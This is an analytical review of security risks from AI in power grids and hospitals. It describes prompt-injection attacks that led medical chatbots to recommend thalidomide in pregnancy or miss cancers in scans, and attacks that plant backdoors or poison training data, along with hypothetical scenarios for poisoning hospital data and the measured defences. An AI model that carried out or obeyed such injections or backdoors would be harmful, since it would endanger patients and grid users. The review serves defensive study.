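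Limits on voltage and current, which are designed to keep the network safe, also do little to prevent financial losses. Most of the harm from Chen and colleagues' backdoor was extra cost, which the limits did not prevent.

Attackers could also compromise relays. In another of NERC's hypothetical cases, a foreign manufacturer hides a way to disable replacement relays, and an adversary uses it during a heatwave. In the grid-assistant scenario from Thapa and colleagues, the bad advice might lead an operator to alter protection settings, so a single false document could both mislead the operator and weaken the relay. This would be less likely if the assistant had no access to those settings and changing them required a separate engineering check.

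A one-way gateway lets measurements leave the OT network but provides no path back in, so an intruder who takes over an AI system on the business side cannot use the gateway to send commands to equipment. CISA prefers this arrangement when data must move to business networks. The gateway suits monitoring and maintenance prediction, but not voltage control, where the model must send commands to equipment. It also cannot stop an operator from manually carrying out a bad recommendation from an AI system.

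Manual operation removes the model from the decision. It can work when a day-ahead forecast is false and operators have hours to revise the schedule, but people are too slow to do a relay's job during a short circuit. Operators also need trustworthy readings, because if they rely on falsified meters they may make the same mistake as the model.

### What NERC requires

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards set minimum security requirements for the systems they cover. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC, lists 14 standards on subjects such as staff training, recovery plans, supply chains and network monitoring in its *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025). None is specifically about AI, although the rules on access and configuration can protect the computers AI runs on.

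In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* on Energy Central, the blogger Tom Alrich points out that NERC drafted almost all the standards before generative AI became important, and that they contain nothing for or against it. He thinks they don't cover a language model that only gives advice, because they apply to systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes. He sees no security problem with such advice unless staff are naive enough to follow it blindly. But the operator in Thapa and colleagues' scenario could accept bad advice because of time pressure, not naivety. If operators often act on recommendations within minutes, advice differs little from control.

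Alrich firmly opposes letting AI agents control the grid. He argues that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure a fault in it has been fixed, while the grid needs complete certainty that an agent won't invent an emergency and disconnect a line. That standard seems too strict, since relays malfunction and human operators make mistakes. His point about repair is stronger, because engineers can usually trace a relay's fault to a part or a setting. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for deciding which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control, treating generative AI separately from older machine learning.

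The standards also protect much of the grid only lightly. According to NERC, most of the OT that runs the bulk power system now falls outside the stricter rules for medium- and high-impact systems. In March, FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, approved a new version of CIP-003 that strengthens security for low-impact systems. It suggests but does not require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), which NERC wants to make compulsory for remote access. That would make it harder for someone with a stolen password to reach meters or training data.

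Communication links have a similar gap. CIP-012 protects data travelling between control centres, but not data sent from a substation to its control centre. False data injection attacks falsify these substation readings. The readings may cross a telecoms company's network unencrypted, using protocols that often lack any check against tampering. NERC cites Salt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against telecoms networks, as a reason not to trust such links. It recommends work towards a standard for encrypting them, which would block tampering in transit but not at the meter.

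Its third urgent recommendation is to speed up work on cloud services, where AI is one of the main uses utilities are adopting. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes NERC's proposed "100-series" standards, which would exist alongside the current ones but be more flexible and better suited to cloud and third-party systems. Buchanan reported in a July presentation, *CIP Roadmap* (2026), that work on all three recommendations had begun and that the cloud project was taking comments until 21 August. None of the recommended changes is specific to AI. Better cloud security could keep intruders away from a model, but it would not show whether the model had already learned from poisoned data.

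### Judgement and measurement

Much of this advice rests on expert judgement. CISA publishes no test results for its recommendations, so a utility cannot learn from its guidance how many attacks human approval would stop or how quickly staff could switch to a fallback. Many of the recommendations are still sensible. The case for a one-way gateway, for example, follows from how it works, but the case for human approval depends on how people behave under pressure, which is much harder to predict without a test.

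NERC scored risks and defences on five-point scales, but describes its method as qualitative and the results as rough categories of high, medium and low. It often lacked objective data on how widely utilities had adopted particular controls and how well utilities would respond to an incident. Its method also tends to make new threats look less likely, because two of the four equally weighted factors used to judge a threat are past incidents and known attack techniques, and an attack that has never happened starts with low scores on both.

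NERC also surveyed the industry, and attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks in the results Buchanan presented. The survey received 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks, and the results were close. The low ranking may also reflect how few utilities depend on AI yet, so it is weak evidence that the danger is small for those that do.

Researchers have tested some individual layers in simulation, as Islam and colleagues did with detectors. A utility cannot multiply a detector's measured miss rate by an assumed error rate for human approval to estimate how often both would fail, because the falsified readings that fool the detector may also fool the person.

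Thapa and colleagues argue that much AI-security research doesn't fit operators' working conditions. Researchers typically run repeatable offline tests on systems with clear boundaries and models they can inspect. Operators have to keep the grid running, get few opportunities to test, depend on old equipment and often buy models whose vendors reveal little about them. A defence that requires full access to the model, many labelled examples of attacks or frequent retraining may work well in research but be impossible to install. For example, a vendor can do adversarial training, but a utility with a closed product usually cannot.

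The two groups also need different measurements. Researchers often report a detector's accuracy or speed. Thapa and colleagues want to measure the time from the start of the problem until staff have contained it, which includes checking and understanding the alarm, getting approval, acting and confirming that the action worked. Responding within a second achieves little if approval then takes an hour.

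This objection is only partly justified, because some of the attack research already assumes a closed model, as in the studies by Islam and colleagues and by Chao and colleagues. Offline tests are also the right place to start, as CISA recommends, because a failed experiment on a live grid could cut off customers. Thapa and colleagues accept that such research is valuable and mainly object that it stops too early.

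The review's evidence is limited. It covers 226 sources, classified by judgement, and only 23 of them deal with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on what AI lets attackers and defenders do. According to the review, operators' constraints appear more clearly in guidance and practitioners' documents than in reproducible experiments. The review cites CISA's guidance among its sources for those constraints, so its agreement with CISA is not independent confirmation.

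Thapa and colleagues propose test environments that include old equipment, vendor-controlled models, operators' real procedures and limited time to intervene. These would measure whether an attack succeeds, how long containment takes and whether the fallback is safe. The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER) plans to expand an AI testbed for securing control systems, according to its *Strategic Plan 2026-2030*. Such a testbed could show whether an operator rejects a bad recommendation in time, and what the relays do if the operator accepts it.

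## How can medical AI be made to give dangerous answers?

Software in a power grid can act on equipment directly, but most medical AI produces text or labels for a person to act on. Chatbots answer patients' questions, and clinical decision support software uses patients' records to advise clinicians on diagnosis, treatment or priority. Other models mark suspected tumours on scans or turn consultations into written notes. A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone believes it, so an attacker needs an answer that is plausible as well as dangerous.

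### Altering a patient's messages

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a chatbot hidden instructions, could make commercial chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation with a patient. In one, a pregnant woman has nausea and the attacker wants the chatbot to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The hidden instructions arrived at the third turn, and the attack counted as successful if the chatbot recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth.

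The instructions used the patient's own details to make the treatment seem reasonable when the recommendation was less dangerous, and cited invented guidelines and research reviews for the most dangerous recommendations.

Lee and colleagues ran each scenario three times on each of three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. That made 108 conversations with an injection and 108 without one for comparison. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4%), while the comparison conversations produced four unsafe recommendations. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide all three times. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice was still present in 75 conversations.

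The 94.4% success rate covers harms of very different severity. Attempts to promote red ginseng account for 45 of the 102 successes, and their main danger is that a patient delays proper treatment. The paper also reports separate rates for "high" and "extremely high" harm, but these don't match its list of scenarios. The list has five extremely harmful scenarios, which should make 45 conversations, but the paper reports 36. The two labels may be swapped, so the overall figure is safer to use.

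Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, with the hidden instructions in the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without the injection, none of the models recommended the drug. Five runs per model show that the attack can work, but are too few to show how often. An attack with a success rate of only 48% would still succeed in all five runs about one time in 40.

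Both experiments assume that the attacker can already alter messages on their way to the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. The results measure how well a model resists after such a break-in, not how common break-ins are. An extension with that much control might also be able to rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, in which case even a perfectly robust model would not protect the patient. The model's weakness matters more when the attacker can only influence what the model reads.

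### False statements in the record

A medical application may read text written by many people. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tests one in which an attacker could write in the free-text fields of a patient's visit record, or in the descriptive data attached to X-rays that the application looks up for comparison. The attacker could do either without controlling anyone's browser.

Injected instructions seem to cause severe harm less often when they are in a retrieved document than when they are in the user's message. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) compared the two on 13 openly available models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Injections in the user's message led to severe clinical harm in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, while injections in a retrieved document did so in 2% to 64%. Document injections still caused at least moderate harm in more than half of cases on every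 model.

These rates are rough. Another AI model judged the harm, and Lee, Jang and Choi recorded a verdict of harmful whenever their software couldn't read the judge's reply, which happened in about 27% of judgements across the whole study. They also assumed that the malicious document had already been retrieved. The comparison still suggests that medical training doesn't protect models, since the four with the highest rates of severe harm from documents had all received extra training on medical text.

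A prompt injection can persuade a model instead of giving it an order. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one passage to the end of the case in each of 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Some passages told the model what to answer, but most tried to persuade it. In one case, the correct treatment for a newborn exposed to HIV was a preventive drug, but the model recommended reassurance after reading an added note that claimed expert consensus. The attacker could write such a note without knowing the patient's findings.

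The added passage changed 29% of correct answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. It changed 52% of correct answers from the older Llama-3.3-70B. Sakib and colleagues also tested systems in which several AI agents take on clinical roles and discuss a case. One such system lowered the rate for Qwen to 22%, but another raised the rate for Llama to 61%.

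Discussion helps when the agents make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote the one that is wrong. Here all the agents read the same false note, so the result is a common-cause failure. In the Llama system, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of false medical claims and included commercial models from 2026. It added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71% to 38%. False claims presented as official, for instance as part of a guideline or discharge note, changed about 70% of the answers that had been correct.

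Models that scored well on the original questions were not always the hardest to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84% of them correctly, but the false sentence changed 65% of those correct answers. GPT-5.4 answered 81% correctly, and the false sentence changed 36% of those. Average accuracy hardly fell when the models saw a true statement supporting the right answer as well as false statements supporting each of the wrong ones, so a false claim is most dangerous when nothing near it contradicts it.

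A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers found that 38% of the misled answers it reviewed could cause serious harm. The panel also checked a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct in only 84% of them once the false sentence was added. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable responses to new information.

This problem has no simple fix, because a clinical model has to take account of the patient's record. A note that a patient once reacted badly to penicillin should change the choice of antibiotic, and the model cannot check whether the reaction happened. The failures in these two studies are more troubling because medical knowledge was often enough to show that the claim was false. Sakib and colleagues found that models that had followed a false note rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked to check it separately,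 and they built a defence on this finding.

Newer models are not always harder to attack. In tests outside medicine, *INFUSE* (2026) found that hidden instructions compromised agents running GPT-5 in 26% of attempts and those running GPT-5.4 in 13%, but those running a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 42%. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 therefore can't be used to estimate how vulnerable its successors are.

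### Instructions hidden in images

Models that can read text in a picture can also follow instructions in it. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, showed this with images from 18 patients with cancer, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. Every image showed a clearly suspicious lesion. In 594 attacks on models from 2024, the researchers added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the accompanying text, the image itself or the image before it.

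| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were too faint or too small for a person to notice easily. These worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models, cutting the share of missed lesions from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

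Clusmann and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots that missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. The study is still useful because its attack method needed no access to the model. Hospitals routinely receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc, and the researchers point out that someone could alter an image before it reaches the hospital's network.

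Some of the same researchers followed this up in Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), *What the model knows but does not say*. They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model, 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images with instructions hidden in them. One attack made the model leave disease out of its summary. In one example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated one contained only general reassurance.

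The other attack made the model recommend nifedipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The model never recommended it without an attack. In one version, the model recommended nifedipine for 35 of the 50 letters, but 30 of its answers revealed the attack by citing an "institutional prescribing note". A second version imitated the control markers that structure a model's input. It succeeded with all 50 letters, and no answer mentioned an instruction. With images, it worked in only 9 of 19 cases.

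Two physicians assessed a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those that left out disease. A summary that omits a cancer can read well, and only someone who knows what the original letter said can spot the omission, but people use summaries to avoid reading the whole letter.

### Altered scans

An attacker can also change a scan, without adding any words, so that a model misreads it but it still looks unaltered to a radiologist. Finlayson and colleagues discussed these evasion attacks on medical machine learning in *Science* in 2019. A radiologist who reads the scan independently can still reach the right diagnosis, since the changes target only the model.

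Someone could instead edit the scan to add or remove a tumour. This would mislead the radiologist as well as the AI, so their agreement would not show that the scan was genuine. The attacker would need to know only how to make a convincing forgery, whereas the first attack requires knowledge of how a particular model processes images. Both attacks require access to the image before anyone interprets it.

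### Poisoned models

Prompt injection affects the conversations or documents an attacker can reach, while poisoning can affect every patient whose case the model handles. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two using real hospital notes in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They tried to make models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary tests. One attack put malicious instructions in the prompt. The other used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and included harmful answers in that set. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

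| Recommendation | Normal model | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.1% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The two attacks had similar effects, but an investigator could find a malicious prompt in a log, whereas the poisoned model gave harmful answers to ordinary requests.

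Standard tests would probably not have revealed the poisoning. The version of GPT-4o that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2% on medical licensing questions, compared with 80.8% for the version trained on clean answers. The gap was wider on a test based on research papers, at 61.2% against 67.7%, but a hospital would need a clean version of the same model for comparison to see it. One small medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, resisted the malicious prompts fairly well, apparently because it was generally poor at following instructions.

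Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) found that medical language models are vulnerable to poisoned training data. An attacker with access to the model's file doesn't need to poison the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by editing about 1% of a model's weights. In one of their examples, an altered model overstates the maximum safe dose of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which could lead a patient to damage their liver.

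Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 false statements. The altered models repeated these statements even when the researchers reworded the question, and their general ability to predict text did not change. If someone uploaded an altered model to a public repository, a hospital could download and install it.

### How many poisoned samples are enough?

A very large dataset may not dilute a few poisoned samples enough to make them harmless. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this for one kind of backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size,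 even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other planted behaviours. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. In the Llama tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers did not test medical models, image models or subtle errors of judgement. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later safety training that commercial models receive, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

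In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) extend the finding to hospitals, arguing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise clinical language models, image classifiers and scheduling software, however large the training set. They support this with laboratory studies of each type of system, but most of the evidence on images comes from everyday pictures and only some from medical datasets. The lower end of their range also conflicts with the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned documents were not enough to compromise the models.

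A more basic difficulty is that the trigger phrase Souly and colleagues used was absent from the clean text, so nothing in that text taught the model to respond to it normally. The main imaging example from Abtahi and colleagues is a model that overlooks disease in one demographic group, and a large dataset would contain many correctly labelled scans from that group. Suppose a million chest X-rays include 100,000 from the targeted group, and 5% of those show pneumonia. In this case a larger dataset would protect the model, because it would train on 5,000 correct examples and 250 false ones and would probably learn the correct answer.

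The results from Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their attack changed the answers to ordinary medical questions, and it grew stronger as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. They report these results by percentage, so they can't fully separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number. However, they conclude that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned examples.

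The claim that a few hundred poisoned samples would be enough is more convincing for a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own notes, if the attacker can use a rare phrase as the trigger. It could also hold for an image model if the trigger were an unusual mark that clean scans lack, but the attacker would then have to get that mark onto the scan of every patient they wanted the model to misdiagnose. The claim remains unproven for a model that fails an entire demographic group without any special mark.

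### Two hypothetical attacks on hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical scenarios. In the first, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned images while the hospital is collecting data to retrain a pneumonia detector. The retrained detector then misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. Staff may attribute the errors to existing inequalities in care, which would delay an investigation. The arithmetic above makes this version of the attack doubtful, but the access it assumes is realistic because many hospital employees handle images in their jobs.

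In another scenario, which needs no insider, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms from a script. AI scribes accurately record what they say, and the hospital later uses the notes to train other models, which learn to treat some warning signs of heart disease as harmless. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruiting the visitors would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They have low confidence in the scenario, which has no precedent and would require hundreds of people to keep the scheme secret for a year or more.

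The scenario shows a weakness that access controls can't remove, because the scribe works properly, nobody breaks into a computer, and the false information enters the record as a patient's own account. Checking for coordinated visits would require comparing records across many patients, which privacy law restricts. Abtahi and colleagues describe these restrictions as practical obstacles for security staff, not an absolute ban.

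Abtahi and colleagues also estimate how long hospitals would take to discover each attack. They estimate 6 to 12 months for the pneumonia detector, and more than a year, or never, for the false patients. For a system that allocates donor organs, they estimate 3 to 5 years, because transplants are few and their results take years to appear. These figures come from expert judgement, and no one has measured them by planting a backdoor in a working hospital system.

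### The healthcare threat profile

The studies above tested models in laboratories, and none reports an attack on AI used to treat real patients. Criminals already extort money from hospitals with ransomware, without exploiting any weakness in medical AI. Attacking the AI itself makes more sense for someone who wants to influence decisions unnoticed. A company could profit if a model slightly favoured its drug, and an insurer could save money if a model underestimated how urgently patients needed care. Other possible attackers include insiders with a grudge, extremists who want to harm a particular group, and states that plant a weakness in a widely used model to exploit later.

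The access an attacker needs varies widely by attack. Prompt injection may require only a false note or a scan from an outside clinic, which patients themselves can supply. Altering a patient's messages requires control of their browser or of software between them and the chatbot. Poisoning requires access to the training data, which many hospital staff have through their normal work, or to an outside supplier's data. A backdoor in a supplier's model could reach many hospitals at once.

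Dangerous medical advice can cause irreversible harm. If a chatbot recommends thalidomide during pregnancy, the drug can injure the fetus before anyone questions the advice, and a patient who consults a chatbot at home may have no clinician to check the answer. In a hospital, a dangerous drug combination can hurt a patient soon after the first doses, while a missed cancer does its damage over months. Unnecessary scans mainly waste time and money, though CT also exposes patients to radiation. Prompt injection usually harms the patients whose messages or records the attacker can reach. A poisoned model may be less likely to harm any one patient, but it can affect thousands.

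How soon anyone would notice a dangerous answer depends on the kind of error. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous prescription within minutes. An omission is harder to spot because the answer contains nothing obviously wrong, and it may come to light only when the patient returns with more advanced disease. Even then, the doctor may see an ordinary missed diagnosis, since clinicians and unpoisoned models also miss cancers. A grid operator can compare yesterday's forecast with the electricity customers used, but a hospital may not learn the right answer for months, and may never learn it if the patient goes elsewhere or dies of another cause. To discover a poisoned model, someone would have to compare the outcomes of many patients and suspect a cause other than bad luck or existing inequalities in care.

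## What layers protect medical AI, and is the clinician one of them?

A power grid has relays that act on their own measurements, whatever its AI recommends. Medicine has few such safeguards. Prescribing software can block a known dangerous drug combination, but no automatic safeguard catches a tumour that a model misses. Hospitals therefore have to rely more on checking the model and its data, and on the clinician who reads its output.

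### Four layers against poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues, who devised the hypothetical attacks on hospitals described earlier, propose four layers of defence against data poisoning.

| Layer | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Comparing the answers of several models; continuous performance audits |
| Active defence | Adversarial training; reducing the weight of suspicious contributions to shared training |
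| Policy and governance | Compulsory testing; staged deployment; plans for responding to incidents |
| Architecture and design | Limiting the influence of any one record; building medical rules into the model; vetting suppliers |

The second layer matters most when several hospitals train a model together. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. An attacker who controls one hospital can send harmful changes. Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation, such as a median, that gives extreme changes little weight. Abtahi and colleagues make this method their main defence for federated learning, but also cite attacks that defeat it by keeping each harmful change within the normal range.

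In the fourth layer, designers limit what a model can output. One of the paper's examples is Dynasmile, a program for orthodontists that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and 8 measurements. If poisoning made it output an anatomically impossible face, a simple check would catch the error. The same kind of check would not catch a false "no pneumonia" from a poisoned pneumonia detector, because that is always a possible answer.

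Fixed rules are more useful for prescriptions. The dangerous combination in the attacks by Yang and colleagues was ibuprofen and warfarin, a blood thinner. Taken together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. A rule against prescribing them together would catch that advice whether it came from a malicious prompt or a poisoned model.

Abtahi and colleagues call it a misconception that hospitals can avoid poisoning by building their own AI, because an insider can poison a hospital's own training data just as easily as data sent to a vendor. Most in-house projects also start from someone else's pre-trained model, which may already contain a backdoor. Hospitals usually have fewer security specialists than a large AI company, too.

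### Looking for unusual disagreement

Abtahi and colleagues propose a detection method called MEDLEY. It runs several models on the same cases and records where their answers differ, instead of merging them into one. The models should come from different suppliers or have different designs, and they can include older versions of the model in use.

The hospital first records how often the models disagree in normal operation. Some disagreement is expected, since even expert radiologists differ on about 3–5% of cases. The software then looks for departures from this baseline, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients or a cluster of disagreements around one kind of decision. Staff investigate these departures rather than every disagreement, and decide whether the cause is a difficult set of cases, a better model or an attack.

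Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of chest X-rays, and the rate for older women rises to 9% after an update. A hospital that X-rays 500 older women a month would see about 45 disagreements instead of 20, which is hard to overlook. A clinic that X-rays 50 would see four or five instead of two, which could easily be chance.

The method depends on the models having different weaknesses. If an attacker poisons one vendor's model, its outputs should differ from those of the others. But different vendors may build on the same pre-trained model, or a hospital may retrain all its models on the same notes. If that shared model or those notes are poisoned, the affected models could agree with each other.

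Abtahi and colleagues suggest that when different models agree with each other but differ from their older versions, the change probably has a legitimate cause, such as a new treatment guideline. That rule could be dangerous in their own scenario, where people are paid to pose as patients. If every model learned from the same false histories, they would all change together, and the hospital would mistake the attack for a legitimate change. For that scenario, the researchers also propose looking for notes with unusually uniform wording, which might expose visitors following a script.

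Nobody has tested MEDLEY against poisoning in a hospital, and Abtahi and colleagues describe it as unvalidated. They leave open how much computing it would need, how many alerts it would produce, how many of those would be false, and how staff would tell poisoning from drift. Their diagram puts MEDLEY in both the first and second layers, so its failure would weaken two of the four layers.

### Defences that researchers have measured

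Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences against the instructions they had hidden in or alongside cancer images. The first was a sentence reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards. The second was a supervisor, a second copy of the same model, which read the first answer, searched the image for malicious content and either repeated the answer or wrote a new one. The third combined both.

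None of these worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%, or from about 35 of 54 attacks to 15. That is a large improvement for one added sentence, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. All four models date from 2024.

The supervisor was the same model looking at the same image, so whatever misled the first copy could also mislead the second. Work by Sakib and colleagues suggests a better arrangement, in which a model judges a suspicious claim separately from the case it appears in.

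Yang and colleagues tested whether having GPT-4o paraphrase each prompt before it reached the attacked model would disrupt their attacks. The table shows the average change in the attacks' success rate across the study's medical tasks. In the last column, the attacker had expected this defence and used paraphrased prompts when poisoning the model.

| Model | Malicious prompt | Poisoned fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning, defence expected |
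|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −33.4% | −42.7% | −10.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −5.7% | −16.9% | +1.1% |

Paraphrasing helped GPT-4o a lot, perhaps because GPT-4o had also written the paraphrases. It helped Llama much less, and an adaptive attacker removed most of the benefit for both models. A hospital could still use paraphrasing as an easy test to check whether a model's advice changes when only the wording does, though a model that passes may still be poisoned.

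Another approach was to inspect the model itself. Poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large values in the weights it added to Llama. When Yang and colleagues shrank the largest values, the success rate of the attack that made the model recommend unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, but several other attacks hardly weakened. This repair requires access to the weights and a clean version of the model for judging which values are too large.

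When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to tell malicious answers from normal ones, it was right less than 1% of the time. Guessing would score far better on an even mixture, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly every malicious answer as normal.

The best measured result comes from a filter that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the figures. Misinformation made up only 0.001% of the poisoned training data, but it increased harmful answers by 4.8% without affecting standard test scores. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged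 was harmful.

The filter has an advantage over a supervising model because poisoned training data cannot change the graph. The filter can use the graph to catch a false statement about a drug, but when a summary leaves out a cancer, there is no statement to check. General medical facts also would not reveal that a patient's allergy record is false. In a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test, a larger share of the filter's alarms would be false.

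### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Clinicians reject much of the bad advice they get from AI, but they accept enough of it that a hospital shouldn't treat their approval as a dependable safeguard. The evidence comes from experiments in which doctors received wrong answers that were either planted by researchers or were the AI's own mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations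 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who saw only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who saw some advice with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. That average includes three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If scores in those cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The errors affected physicians despite their 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training had helped.

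The way an AI presents its answer may affect how often doctors accept its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4.

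| Format of the advice | Radiologists who matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for one that isn't on it. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group, apparently because radiologists could follow the argument and see where it failed.

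These percentages are based on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave the list, judging by its first choice. Some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without any advice.

A more serious limitation for security is that GPT-4's reasoning was not designed to mislead. In the attacks by Lee and colleagues, the hidden instructions included invented guidelines supporting the most dangerous treatments. Reasoning written to deceive may be much harder to fault than reasoning that is wrong by accident. Other research already casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *Performance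 of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI answers removed much of the benefit that less experienced doctors had gained from AI, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

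| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a false suggestion. The study imitates one feature of a backdoor quite well, since a backdoored model also earns trust that the attacker later exploits. But 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a careful attacker would need, and readers might be even less alert if errors were rare.

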